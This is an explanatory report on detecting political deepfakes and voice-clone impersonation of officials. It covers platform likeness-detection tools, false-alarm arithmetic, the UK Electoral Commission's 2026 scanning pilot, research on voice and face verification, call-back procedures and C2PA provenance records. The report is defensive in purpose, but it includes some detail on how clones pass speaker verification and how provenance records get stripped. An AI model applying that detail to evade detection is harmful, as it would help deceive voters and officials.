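The voter's video is the most worrying of these. A politician embarrassed by real footage has a reason to call it fake, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. With a likeness claim, the politician could get the video blocked and leave the voter to argue that it is real. If the voter had trimmed the clip or added captions, it might not count as "unedited".

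YouTube has not explained how it would settle such a dispute. Relying on general-purpose detectors would be risky, because some of them flagged many genuine videos as fake in the Purdue benchmark. The voter's original file, or a second recording from someone else in the room, would be better evidence.

Rijo also notes that YouTube's announcement gave no time limit for reviewing disputes and did not say whether a person looks at every one or how many succeed. Some creators had reported in November 2025 that YouTube rejected their appeals within minutes, which made them doubt that anyone had read them. But slow reviews can also do harm. If a claim blocks a satirical video three days before a vote and the review takes a week, the video stays blocked until after the election even if the satirist wins the dispute.

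Social Media Today reports that a likeness claim on YouTube doesn't count as a strike, a formal warning that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. The uploader can see who filed the claim and whose face or voice it concerns. Under its older complaint process, YouTube promised not to give the uploader the complainant's name without consent.

### TikTok's service for public figures

TikTok also began with creators, and in July 2026 it was testing likeness detection with some of them in the United States, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*. Participants proved their identity to Jumio, an outside verification company, with an ID and a live selfie scan. TikTok then checked new uploads and showed participants possible matches. They could report single posts or whole accounts.

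Reporting whole accounts would have helped in Ireland, where a presenter who spotted an earlier fake could have reported the "RTÉ News AI" account before it posted the Connolly video.

On 20 November 2026, TikTok announced a global service for public figures, with elections due in nine EU countries over the following year. Reports differ slightly on who can use it. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, mentions politicians and accounts with many followers but gives no minimum follower count. Закон і Бізнес's *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), from a Ukrainian legal newspaper, says that officials, politicians and official accounts get access first. Both can be right, because TikTok is introducing the service gradually.

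In *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, Kitson (2026) explains that a certified outside company again checks each person's identity. The software then notifies the person when it finds a suspicious video or account, which they can report to TikTok's safety staff for investigation. TikTok's Francesca Scapolo said the tool would help politicians find "potentially AI-generated content that has been shared potentially without their consent". Somebody still has to judge whether the content is AI-generated and whether it was shared without consent. TikTok has also said that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs, which would leave fewer people to make those judgements.

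TikTok may run its checks in a different order from YouTube. According to the instructions creators saw in July, TikTok searches AI-generated content for their likeness. If this means that it first picks out synthetic videos and then compares faces, politicians should see far fewer genuine clips in their results. But any fake the first step missed would never reach the second. If the first step recognised 70% of fakes and the face search matched 90% of those, TikTok would find 63% of all fakes. Hoax makers are also the least likely to label their videos as AI-generated, so TikTok would need a good general-purpose detector to find those videos.

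### Meta's checks on advertisements

Rijo points out that the idea of matching public figures' faces predates YouTube's use of it. In October 2024, Meta announced a test of facial recognition to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures. When Meta's systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the public figure's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the offer is a scam, it blocks the advertisement.

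In a scam advertisement, a real photograph of a finance minister beside a fake investment scheme is just as harmful as a synthetic one. But a deepfake of a candidate resigning doesn't ask anybody for money, and the Connolly video was an ordinary post, so a check on scam advertisements would not have helped against it. In March 2026, Meta's own oversight body told the company to do better on deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Use of deepfakes to manipulate social media users grows*.

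Each of these systems covers only its own company's services. Pickett would have to enrol with YouTube and TikTok separately, and neither search would find a copy on X.

### Parody, criticism and officials' requests

Before likeness detection, politicians could complain about a video only if they or their staff came across it, and they probably never saw most satire with a few hundred views. An enrolled official now gets a list of possible matches with a removal button beside each. Even if YouTube judged complaints as it did before, officials would file more of them, and some of the extra complaints would succeed when they shouldn't.

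YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that detection "does not guarantee removal" and promises to preserve parody and satire "even when used to critique world leaders or influential figures". The realism test also gives some protection, because an obvious cartoon of Pickett would not qualify for removal. The identity check stops a stranger from filing requests in her name, and YouTube's complaint form warns against false claims.

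These rules can easily separate Connolly's fake resignation from the joke about the donkeys. The Cuomo campaign's attack ad on Mamdani is harder to classify because it was campaign speech about a candidate, which falls close to the public-interest exception, but Mamdani had not agreed to the depiction. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about it, and under a system of claims and disputes the outcome may depend on which side has more staff. A student who makes satirical videos without a campaign's lawyers may delete one rather than argue.

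Genuine footage is also at some risk of removal. If a critic reposts an awkward minute of a speech from Pickett's own channel, Pickett can't use the privacy rules against it, but she can submit a copyright request from the same screen. YouTube asks people to first consider fair use, the American rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, but an official who wanted the clip gone would have an incentive to read that rule narrowly.

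TikTok's standard for public figures is less clear. The company's service helps them report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent. But in 2024, the rules in TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* required permission only for depicting private adults. For public figures, the company prohibited misleading content, such as a fake endorsement or a false scene of someone bullying them. If safety staff still apply that standard, TikTok would leave up a harmless joke that a politician reported. Neither CP24 nor Kitson describes how the person who posted a video could contest a report.

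In the United States, copyright holders have a federal takedown procedure, but there is no equivalent for a person's likeness, so YouTube largely writes its own rules. The company supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and appearance. Platforms would have to act quickly on takedown requests, according to Axios. A platform that risked a penalty for leaving a deepfake up, but not for removing a parody, would have good reason to remove both. The risk to parody would depend largely on how the law treated political satire.

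The best check on officials would be for YouTube to publish their requests, or at least how many they made and how many succeeded. Its announcement of the pilot doesn't mention doing this. The uploader's right to see who filed a claim is a partial substitute, because a comedian who learns that a mayor tried to block a sketch can make that public.

### Few removal requests, no error rates

When YouTube opened the pilot for politicians in March 2026, it said creators using the service had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, told journalists that most of what they found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

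This is some evidence against the fear of mass takedowns, but YouTube gave no numbers, and the creators were mostly entertainers. A fan's AI-generated clip of MrBeast can bring him more viewers, but a candidate gains nothing from a fake resignation and may also want to suppress mockery that an entertainer would welcome. The number of takedown requests from officials during a campaign would be more useful, but the pilot had only just begun when Hanif spoke.

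A low number of removal requests also doesn't show how accurate the search is. Creators might have made few requests because few harmful fakes existed, or because the search missed them. Neither YouTube nor TikTok appears to have published the share of fakes that its search misses, or the share of its matches that are actually genuine footage or another person. The second figure will matter more as millions of people enrol and the number of possible lookalikes grows.

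YouTube tells people not to worry if their list is empty, because this means it has not detected any unauthorised use of their face. Without a miss rate, Pickett can't tell how much an empty list should reassure her. Her staff could run a small test by making ten harmless, clearly labelled fakes of her, uploading them from another account and counting how many appear in her list. But even if all ten appeared, the search could be missing as many as a quarter of such fakes, and a hoaxer's fakes might be harder to detect than the ones her staff made.

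## False alarms and misses when millions of posts are scanned

Very few of the videos that people upload to a large platform are deepfakes of politicians. Even a detector that rarely mistakes genuine videos for fakes can therefore flag far more genuine videos than fakes, because it checks so many genuine ones. This problem is hard to see in benchmark results, where fakes can be much more common. About four-fifths of the videos in the Purdue collection were fake, but on a platform the share might be one in 10,000.

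### How many flags are correct

Suppose a platform receives *N* uploads, and a share *p* of them are fake. A detector that catches a share *t* of the fakes produces *Npt* correct flags. The other *N*(1 − *p*) uploads are genuine, and a false alarm rate of *f* adds *N*(1 − *p*)*f* wrong flags. The share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

*N* cancels out, so a platform with twice as many uploads has twice as many flags to review, but the same proportion of them are correct.

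In a hypothetical example, 10 million uploads include 1,000 fakes, and the detector catches 90% of them. It correctly flags 900 fakes, but the number of wrong flags depends on the false alarm rate. The last column is based on a reviewer spending two minutes on each flag.

| False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 999,900 | 0.09% | 33,360 |
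| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 3,363 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 363 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 63 |
| 0.001% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 33 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would watch 111 genuine videos for every fake. The work would take more than seven times the roughly 450 hours Full Fact spent on monitoring during the whole 2024 UK general election campaign.

The lower rows are optimistic because a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms would also miss more fakes. On the Purdue videos, Hive missed two-thirds of the fakes and still had a false alarm rate of about 9%. A very low false alarm rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a buyer would need to run the detector on about 30,000 genuine videos without a single false alarm.

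Raising *p* is often easier than lowering *f*. Suppose the platform runs the detector only on the 100,000 uploads whose captions mention a candidate, and these include 800 of the 1,000 fakes. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector produces 720 correct flags and 992 wrong ones, so its precision rises from 0.9% to 42%. But it never checks the other 200 fakes, so it catches 72% of the total instead of 90%.

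Precision is much higher for videos already reported by someone. If half the clips candidates complain about are fake, the same detector is correct for 99% of the ones it flags.

*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the British government rejected peers' calls for a ban on the grounds that there is no "reliable" way of telling what is real online. This is a good objection to blocking uploads automatically, but a weaker one to a ban that relies on complaints. When a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, he knew it was false and reported it. The police took no action because the video did not meet the legal test for a crime, so a better detector would not have helped.

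### Matching every face with every enrolled person

A face search has a different problem, because it compares each face with everyone who has enrolled. The expected number of false matches is roughly

faces × people enrolled × false match rate

Comparing 10 million faces with 1,000 enrolled people takes 10 billion comparisons. If the software makes one false match per million comparisons, it produces about 10,000 false matches. With 100,000 people enrolled, it produces about a million, and nearly one face in ten matches somebody by mistake.

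Joan Pickett, the invented candidate for mayor, might not notice the change, because each enrolled person gets about ten false matches on average in both cases. Someone with a common type of face could get many more. YouTube asks enrolled people to review their own matches, so the work is shared among them. If a platform's staff or an election office reviewed the matches instead, their workload would grow a hundredfold.

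A second test that checks whether the video is synthetic can remove most of this work. Suppose each enrolled person also appears in ten genuine clips, and the second test has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | 1,000 people enrolled | 100,000 people enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Genuine clips of enrolled people | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong flags after the second test | 200 | 20,000 |

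However, the second test adds its own misses to those of the face search.

The table assumes that everyone the software mistakes for an enrolled person appears in a genuine video. If a tenth of the million false matches came from AI-generated videos of other people, the second test would correctly label about 90,000 of those videos synthetic and send them to reviewers. The test therefore becomes less useful as harmless synthetic video becomes more common.

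### The UK pilot of May 2026

The UK's Electoral Commission piloted this kind of scanning from April to June 2026, covering the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. In its launch statement, the Commission said the system would look for deepfake audio and video that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates, such as a video claiming that a candidate had withdrawn or an audio clip of a candidate seeming to make offensive remarks.

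*Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the software gave each item a confidence score and that an analyst reviewed every potential deepfake before the Commission acted. Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, told MPs at a hearing that several private companies ran the technology (UK Parliament). The Commission hired them with help from the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that evaluates deepfake detection tools. Neither the launch statement nor Rangarajan's evidence names the companies or their tools.

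In October, Rangarajan said the system had analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of those "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police, Ball reports. Rangarajan said the posts had not had a large effect.

The ten referrals out of 147 flagged items don't give the software's precision, which is the share of flagged items that were actually synthetic, because the analysts were also deciding whether an item was seriously misleading. The other 137 could include jokes, crude fakes that nobody would believe and genuine recordings. If all ten referred items were synthetic, the precision could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

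The Commission's treatment of labelled videos shows how far apart the two questions can be. A candidate in Glasgow posted AI-generated campaign videos, each marked as an "illustrative AI scene". The Commission said that the labels put them outside the pilot's scope, according to Full Fact's *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events*. A detector that flagged these videos would have been correct, but the Commission would have had no reason to refer them. (Exempting everything with a label would be risky, though, since YouTube's copy of the Connolly video had one too.)

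Even if all 137 were genuine, the false alarm rate would be about one in 22,000 posts, far lower than any detector achieved on the Purdue videos. The rate may be low partly because some of the three million posts contained no audio or video and so could not have caused this kind of false alarm. The companies may also have filtered the posts by topic or set a strict threshold. Rangarajan's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

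It is also unclear whether the system searched for named candidates. The launch statement mentions fakes of candidates but not a list of candidates or any process for enrolling them. More than 25,000 people stood, according to the Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026). If each of the three million posts had contained one face, comparing every face with every candidate would have produced about 75,000 false matches at a rate of one per million comparisons. The system raised only 147 flags, so it probably did not run a face search on that scale, unless it used a far more accurate matcher or discarded most matches with a second test.

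Searching for names or following accounts would take fewer resources. Full Fact's software checked claims by many of the candidates, using a list of their social media accounts from the group Democracy Club, according to Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026). Following candidates' accounts works well for finding out what they say, but a hoaxer usually posts from another account.

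### Why nobody knows what the scanner missed

To calculate a miss rate, the Commission would need to know how many fakes the software did not flag. Checking a random sample of unflagged posts would not help much. If analysts watched 3,000 of them and found no fakes, there could still be as many as 3,000 fakes among the three million.

The Commission could learn more by comparing its results with another source, such as the tip line readers use to alert Full Fact to claims. Suppose the scanner found ten serious fakes and a tip line found eight, with four appearing on both lists. The scanner would have caught half of the tip line's fakes, which suggests that it caught about half of all serious fakes and that there were about 20 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because both methods are better at finding fakes that spread widely.

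Voter surveys don't show how many posts are deepfakes. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports that 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or AI-generated item about a candidate or politician before the May elections. Lowther (2026), in *Learning from the 2026 elections*, says the Commission's report on the English elections put the figure for deepfakes at about one in ten. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since Lepper's figure includes any AI-generated image, and many of those are harmless. A single popular fake can also account for thousands of sightings, and people often mistake genuine recordings for fakes.

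Rangarajan had promised MPs a full evaluation once the pilot ended. Lowther, summarising the report on the English elections, says the pilot found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread, but gives no error rates. The finding is plausible, since Full Fact reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 general election, which it thought was shaped more by ordinary political spin than by sophisticated deepfakes. But a scanner with a high miss rate would also have found few fakes, so the pilot is only weak evidence that deepfakes were rare.

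### Warning a candidate within three hours

The Commission now wants to tell candidates and parties about significant deepfakes within three hours of their first appearance. Rangarajan chose three hours because a video takes roughly that long to go viral. To save time, the Commission does not try to find out who made a fake before it responds. Rangarajan told MPs that tracing and prosecuting the maker takes months or years.

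The three hours begin when somebody posts the video, so they include the time the software takes to find it. An analyst then has to decide whether the video is synthetic, whether it is a joke and whether it is serious enough to justify a warning. If the video falsely announces that a candidate has withdrawn, the analyst can easily check by asking the candidate. The Commission's other example, a recording of offensive remarks, is much harder to check because a candidate can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

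The pilot's average workload was light, at roughly two flags a day, but someone has to be available at all hours, and the flags may arrive together. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. Suppose 60 flags come in on the night before an election, an hour after the videos appeared, and each takes 15 minutes to review. The Commission would have two hours left to do 15 hours of work, so it would need eight analysts. Grouping copies of the same video would reduce the work.

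The Commission could set a higher standard for publicly calling a clip fake than for privately alerting a candidate to a suspicious one. A private alert does little harm if the clip turns out to be genuine. Publicly calling a genuine clip fake is much worse, and Eichler points out that such a mistake could itself become a source of misinformation. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the media regulator Ofcom, warns that overreacting to disinformation may be a greater threat than disinformation itself. The committee is concerned with free expression in general, but its warning would clearly apply to a regulator that wrongly called a real recording fake in the last days of a campaign.

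A warning also does not remove the video. Irish officials spotted the Connolly fake within minutes, yet it apparently stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours. The UK Commission can ask platforms to take something down but cannot order them to. Sarah Mackie, who leads its work in Scotland, has said it wants that power, according to Briefly's *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*. For now, a three-hour warning mainly helps the candidate deny the fake sooner.

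The Commission paid for the pilot from its existing budget and told MPs that a permanent system would raise the question of resources. Rangarajan has since said that another body might be better at monitoring social media on a large scale. Whichever body does it will need to keep trained analysts ready between elections, because a British general election can be called at short notice.

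## Checking who is speaking in a live call or voice message

In mid-June 2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025) reports that the voice was artificially generated. The software used is not publicly known.

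The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that the department warned every embassy and consulate. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled any recipients.

A few weeks earlier, senators, governors and business leaders had received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The calls did not come from her number, but some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated (SecurityWeek). Wiles told associates that someone had hacked her phone's contacts, which would explain how the impostor got so many private numbers (Krebs on Security, 2025). The FBI did not suspect a foreign state, and the purpose was unclear at the time of the first reports. The Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating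 Susie Wiles* adds that the impostor asked questions Wiles should have been able to answer herself, something a recipient who knew her could notice without any software.

The two cases fit a pattern that goes back to at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). The impostor usually starts with a text message on a subject the recipient knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an app such as Signal or WhatsApp. Later, the impostor asks for money, documents, introductions or a login code.

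### Cases from 2026

In the most expensive documented case of 2026, a businessman in Singapore received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom video call in which Wong and other officials appeared to discuss the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. He then transferred at least S$4.9 million. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real Cabinet Secretary, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

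In Mexico, police arrested a former state treasurer, three relatives and a bodyguard on suspicion of posing as officials from the presidency, the Supreme Court and state governments. Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reports that they allegedly used cloned voices to fake conversations between officials, then sent these conversations to politicians and businesspeople to make their extortion demands more convincing. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) describes judges and governors as the extortion victims, but Diario Amanecer's more detailed account describes them as the people impersonated.

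The FBI warned that scammers had also cloned candidates' voices before the US midterm elections to steal money and voters' data (reported in Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation, with or without AI, rose from 17,300 in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025 (FEDagent, *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*).

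### Why platform scans miss these messages

YouTube can search uploads because it has a readable copy of each one. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the devices at either end can read them. Enrolling in every likeness detection service would not have alerted Rubio to the voicemails, and the UK Electoral Commission's scanner would not have found them either.

Any check therefore has to happen at the recipient's end. The recipient of a voicemail can save the file and send it to a forensic analyst. A live call leaves much less time, because the check has to finish before the recipient agrees to something.

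### Verifying an enrolled voice

Suppose a town's election office wants to know whether a caller is really Joan Pickett, the invented candidate for mayor. Pickett first visits the office with identification and speaks for a few minutes. Software turns the recording into an embedding and stores it as her template.

When somebody later phones claiming to be Pickett, the software makes an embedding of the caller's speech and calculates its cosine similarity to the template, which is the match score. A presence test then checks that a live person is speaking. It might ask the caller to repeat three random words, which an old recording of Pickett could not do. The system uses both results to accept the call, reject it or pass it to a member of staff. On video, the system uses a face template and asks the caller to turn their head.

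A match score is good at keeping out strangers, but a clone is built to match the target's voice. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a system resists such clones in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They set the threshold so that the system would accept only one stranger in 10,000, then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of genuine speech from each person.

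| Program | How it makes the voice | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Reads out typed text | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Reads out typed text | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Converts another person's speech | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two genuine recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, so the clones' scores overlap with those of real speakers. A threshold of 0.7 would stop many more clones but also turn away many genuine callers. The random words do not solve the problem, because an impostor can type them into a text-to-speech program or say them through a voice converter, if it runs fast enough.

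Hong and colleagues trained the verifier they describe themselves, on celebrity interviews, though they present this as a failure of commercial systems. A bank's product might do better or worse. In one respect, public figures are at more risk than the test suggests, because a cloner can find far more than 20 minutes of a senator's speech.

### Adding a synthesis detector

A general-purpose synthesis detector for audio can reject a clone even when the clone matches the template. Hong and colleagues trained one on clones from their three programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same programs, but 24.84% on 326 recordings that included speech from eight generators it had not been trained on.

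Of 1,000 GPT-SoVITS clones, 562 would pass the voice match. If the voice match and the detector failed independently, a detector with the lower error rate would let through about five of those 562. One with the higher rate would let through about 140 and would also reject a quarter of genuine callers. The two checks may not fail independently, though, since a very good clone could be harder for both to catch.

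Background noise is also a problem for calls taken outside a studio. When the researchers added noise with a tenth of the power of the speech, the detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training the detector on noisy recordings lowered this to 2.55%, which suggests that buyers should ask whether a product was trained this way.

### Asking a video caller to move

A head turn by itself no longer proves much about who is calling, because a real-time face swap copies the impostor's movements. But an unusual movement can cause visible errors in the swap, which give a general-purpose detector more evidence.

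Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. In 72 of the sessions, the volunteer wore someone else's face, using either DeepFaceLive, for which people have already published models of public figures, or FaceFusion, which needs only a few photographs. The swapped video reached the test system through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as an ordinary webcam. Each volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed several random actions.

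The detector's AUC was 87.8% while people held still and 98.8% when the researchers averaged its scores over the actions. Turning or leaning the head seemed to help most, although the ranking is uncertain with only six volunteers. Changing expression made no clear difference. Covering part of the face with a hand reduced the AUC against FaceFusion from 91.0% to 84.0%. FaceFusion was running with a mask designed to keep hands in front of the swapped face, which may explain the drop, but the researchers did not repeat the test without the mask. Someone who checks a caller by asking them to pass a hand across their face could be falsely reassured.

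The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Even if the sessions had been independent, the true rejection rate for genuine sessions could be between about 3% and 26%. The team excluded sessions that timed out, some of which may have involved genuine people who struggled with the instructions.

Rejecting one genuine caller in nine would be a serious nuisance in a minister's office. If one call in 100 were an attack, more than nine in ten rejected callers would be genuine, so a rejection should lead to another check rather than an accusation.

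The face swaps were also slower. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. The FBI lists lag as a warning sign, but few people would notice half a second on a video call, and a slow connection could cause the same delay. Even when software measured it, response time alone had an AUC of only 73.2%.

A much simpler presence test, such as asking an unexpected question, might have exposed the Singapore call. Police concluded from the footage that the videos of the officials were pre-recorded, with false speech laid over them. All the sound came from one account, and the lips did not match the words, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The fake Wong did acknowledge the victim's attendance, but the scammers could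 have prepared that in advance. An unexpected question would have been harder to prepare for, although a businessman who believes he is in a meeting of heads of government may not feel able to interrupt.

### Watching where the caller looks

In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) tried a check that doesn't require the caller to do anything. People tend to look at the other person's face more when they listen than when they speak. The software estimates where on the screen the caller is looking and compares this with the position of the other person's eyes, nose and mouth, taking into account who is talking. A face swap that reproduces the eyes imperfectly should disrupt the usual gaze pattern.

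The researchers recorded 47 volunteers in conversations of about 11 minutes, then made two face-swapped versions of each recording. The detector was right 82% of the time overall. It was 99% accurate on fakes from FaceShifter, which works from a single photograph, but only 73% accurate on the more convincing DeepFaceLive. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of the material was fake, so a detector that labelled everything fake would have scored about 67%.

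Each decision needs about a minute of video. Combining 60 overlapping decisions raised accuracy on DeepFaceLive to only about 80%, and it takes about seven minutes, which is long enough for an impostor to ask for a lot.

The method also requires the location of the other person's face on the caller's screen. That was easy to establish in the experiment, but an impostor could move or shrink the window. Glare on glasses made the gaze estimates very inaccurate. Kohler and colleagues warn that the detector could wrongly flag people with strabismus, in which the eyes point in different directions, and people whose social differences affect their gaze. It handles only one-to-one calls, so it would not have worked on the Singapore meeting, and voicemails like the fake Rubio's have no gaze to track.

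### Calling back, code words and known accounts

Current official advice relies mainly on procedures that work however good the voice clone is. The FBI recommends independently finding a phone number for the supposed caller and ringing it. The bureau also recommends using an established channel to confirm the change when a known contact gets in touch from a new number or app. A foreign minister who received the Rubio voicemail could have asked the US embassy to put a call through.

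The Singapore victim learned the truth this way only after he had paid. The non-disclosure agreement may have discouraged him from asking anyone sooner. A demand for secrecy or speed should make a call-back more urgent, because impostors have good reason to prevent one.

The call should not go through the account that sent the message, because someone else may control that account. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported in March that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of messaging accounts and could send messages from them. Authentication shows which account sent a message, but not who was using it. It would still have been better evidence than the Rubio account's display name, which anyone could have typed.

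A code word is quicker than a call-back. The caller has to give a word that the two people agreed on earlier, which a cloner cannot learn from public speeches. The FBI suggests code words for families, but an official could also use them with close staff and regular contacts. They should agree on the word in person, because hackers could later read one sent by Signal. In June, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) described hackers tricking people into giving up the recovery keys for their message backups, which let the hackers read old conversations.

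The FBI also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, though it concedes that a clone "can sound nearly identical". Singapore's police give firmer advice, which people can follow without judging whether the person on the call is real. They say the country's officials will never ask anyone to transfer money or reveal bank login details by email, phone or video call.

### Who each method protects

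| Method | Who is protected | What the official has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back | The person called | Keep a known number staffed | People forget, or feel unable to ask |
| Code word | Both, if each can ask for it | Agree on a word in advance | Works only with existing contacts |
| Voice or face template | The person called | Enrol | A good clone can match it |
| Synthesis detector | The person called | Nothing | New generators and noise |
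| Gesture test | The person called | Perform the actions | Rejects some genuine callers |
| Account security | The official, then their contacts | Use two-factor login and never share codes | Does not stop an impostor with a new account |

Officials also benefit when the people they deal with make these checks, because a failed impersonation does less damage to the official's reputation. Rubio could not make a foreign minister call back, but he could control his own accounts and how easy it was to reach his office.

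The Wiles case shows that securing an official's phone also helps protect other people, because an impostor can use a stolen contact list to choose whom to call. Krebs on Security reports that after the FBI briefed congressional staff on such threats, Senator Ron Wyden complained that the bureau was not doing enough to recommend stronger protections already built into most phones.

Voters who hear a candidate's cloned voice asking for a donation have fewer options than a foreign minister. They have no code word and are unlikely to have the candidate's template or a detector. But they can hang up, find the campaign's number themselves and call it before donating.

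## Signed records of where media came from

An election office can attach a signed record to its own videos so that voters can check where they came from without calling the office. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, maintains the standard for such records, known as Content Credentials.

### One video from camera to screen

Suppose the election office in Joan Pickett's invented town films its chief clerk announcing that the polls close at 8 p.m. The camera starts the record by writing assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds. Every record must contain two of them, one listing the actions performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited", and one giving a hash that binds the record to the file.

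A hash is a number that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel in a video changes the hash. The common SHA-256 function has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, so a forger has no realistic chance of making a different video with the same hash.

The camera then gathers hashes of the assertions into a short summary, called the claim, and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number stored in the camera:

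signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone with the matching public key can check the result:

Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true or false

The public key is enough to check a signature but not to make one.

A voter's software still has to check whose key it is. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular product. The software checks whether that authority is on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank.

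Back at the office, an employee trims the footage and adds captions in Adobe Premiere. The exported video no longer matches the camera's hash, so Premiere adds a second record with its own hash and signature. This record lists the camera footage as an "ingredient", describes the edits and notes whether the camera's record was intact when the employee imported the footage. The office can also get a signed time stamp from an outside service, which proves that the video existed by that date.

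Finally, the office uploads the video. Platforms usually re-encode uploads, which changes the hash again. A platform could add a third record that lists the office's video as its ingredient, and viewers could then trace the copy back to the camera. If the platform only copied the old record to the re-encoded file, the check would fail.

| What happened to the video | What the software finds | What a viewer should see |
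|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed it after signing | Hash and signature match, and the authority is on the list | The signer, the tools and the edits |
| Someone altered it and left the record attached | The hash doesn't match | Nothing, or a warning |
| Someone removed the record | No record | Nothing |
| Someone signed it with a home-made key | The signature matches, but no listed authority backs the key | No trusted signer |

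Under C2PA's specification, software should not display details from a record that fails the check. If it does, it must warn viewers not to attribute them to the signer. On a site that shows nothing, an altered video therefore looks the same as one that never had a record. A forger would probably remove the record anyway. Taking a screenshot removes it, as does uploading the file to most platforms, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

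C2PA has a way to recover lost records. The office can store a copy of the record in an online repository and embed an identifying number in the picture as an invisible watermark. Software that finds the number can look up the record. If there is no watermark, the software can search with a fingerprint, a summary of the picture that stays roughly the same after compression.

Because fingerprint matches are approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review them. If a forger changed only the clerk's mouth, so that she announced a 6 p.m. closing time, the fake might still match the genuine video and bring up its record. Comparing the two videos would reveal the change, but a voter who saw only that a record existed could wrongly trust the fake.

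### Attaching a name to the signature

A valid signature shows who vouches for a file, not that its content is true. If the clerk misread the closing time, every check would still pass. A hoaxer could also use a signing camera to film a deepfake playing on a screen, and the record would accurately describe the result as camera footage. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) likewise distinguishes provenance, a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents events.

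The signers in the example so far are a camera and an editing program. Since version 2.0 of its specification, released in January 2024, C2PA's own signatures have identified hardware and software, not people. A hoaxer can buy the same editing program as the election office, and a fake exported from it could carry a valid signature from a trusted product, although the record could show that the imported footage had no recorded history.

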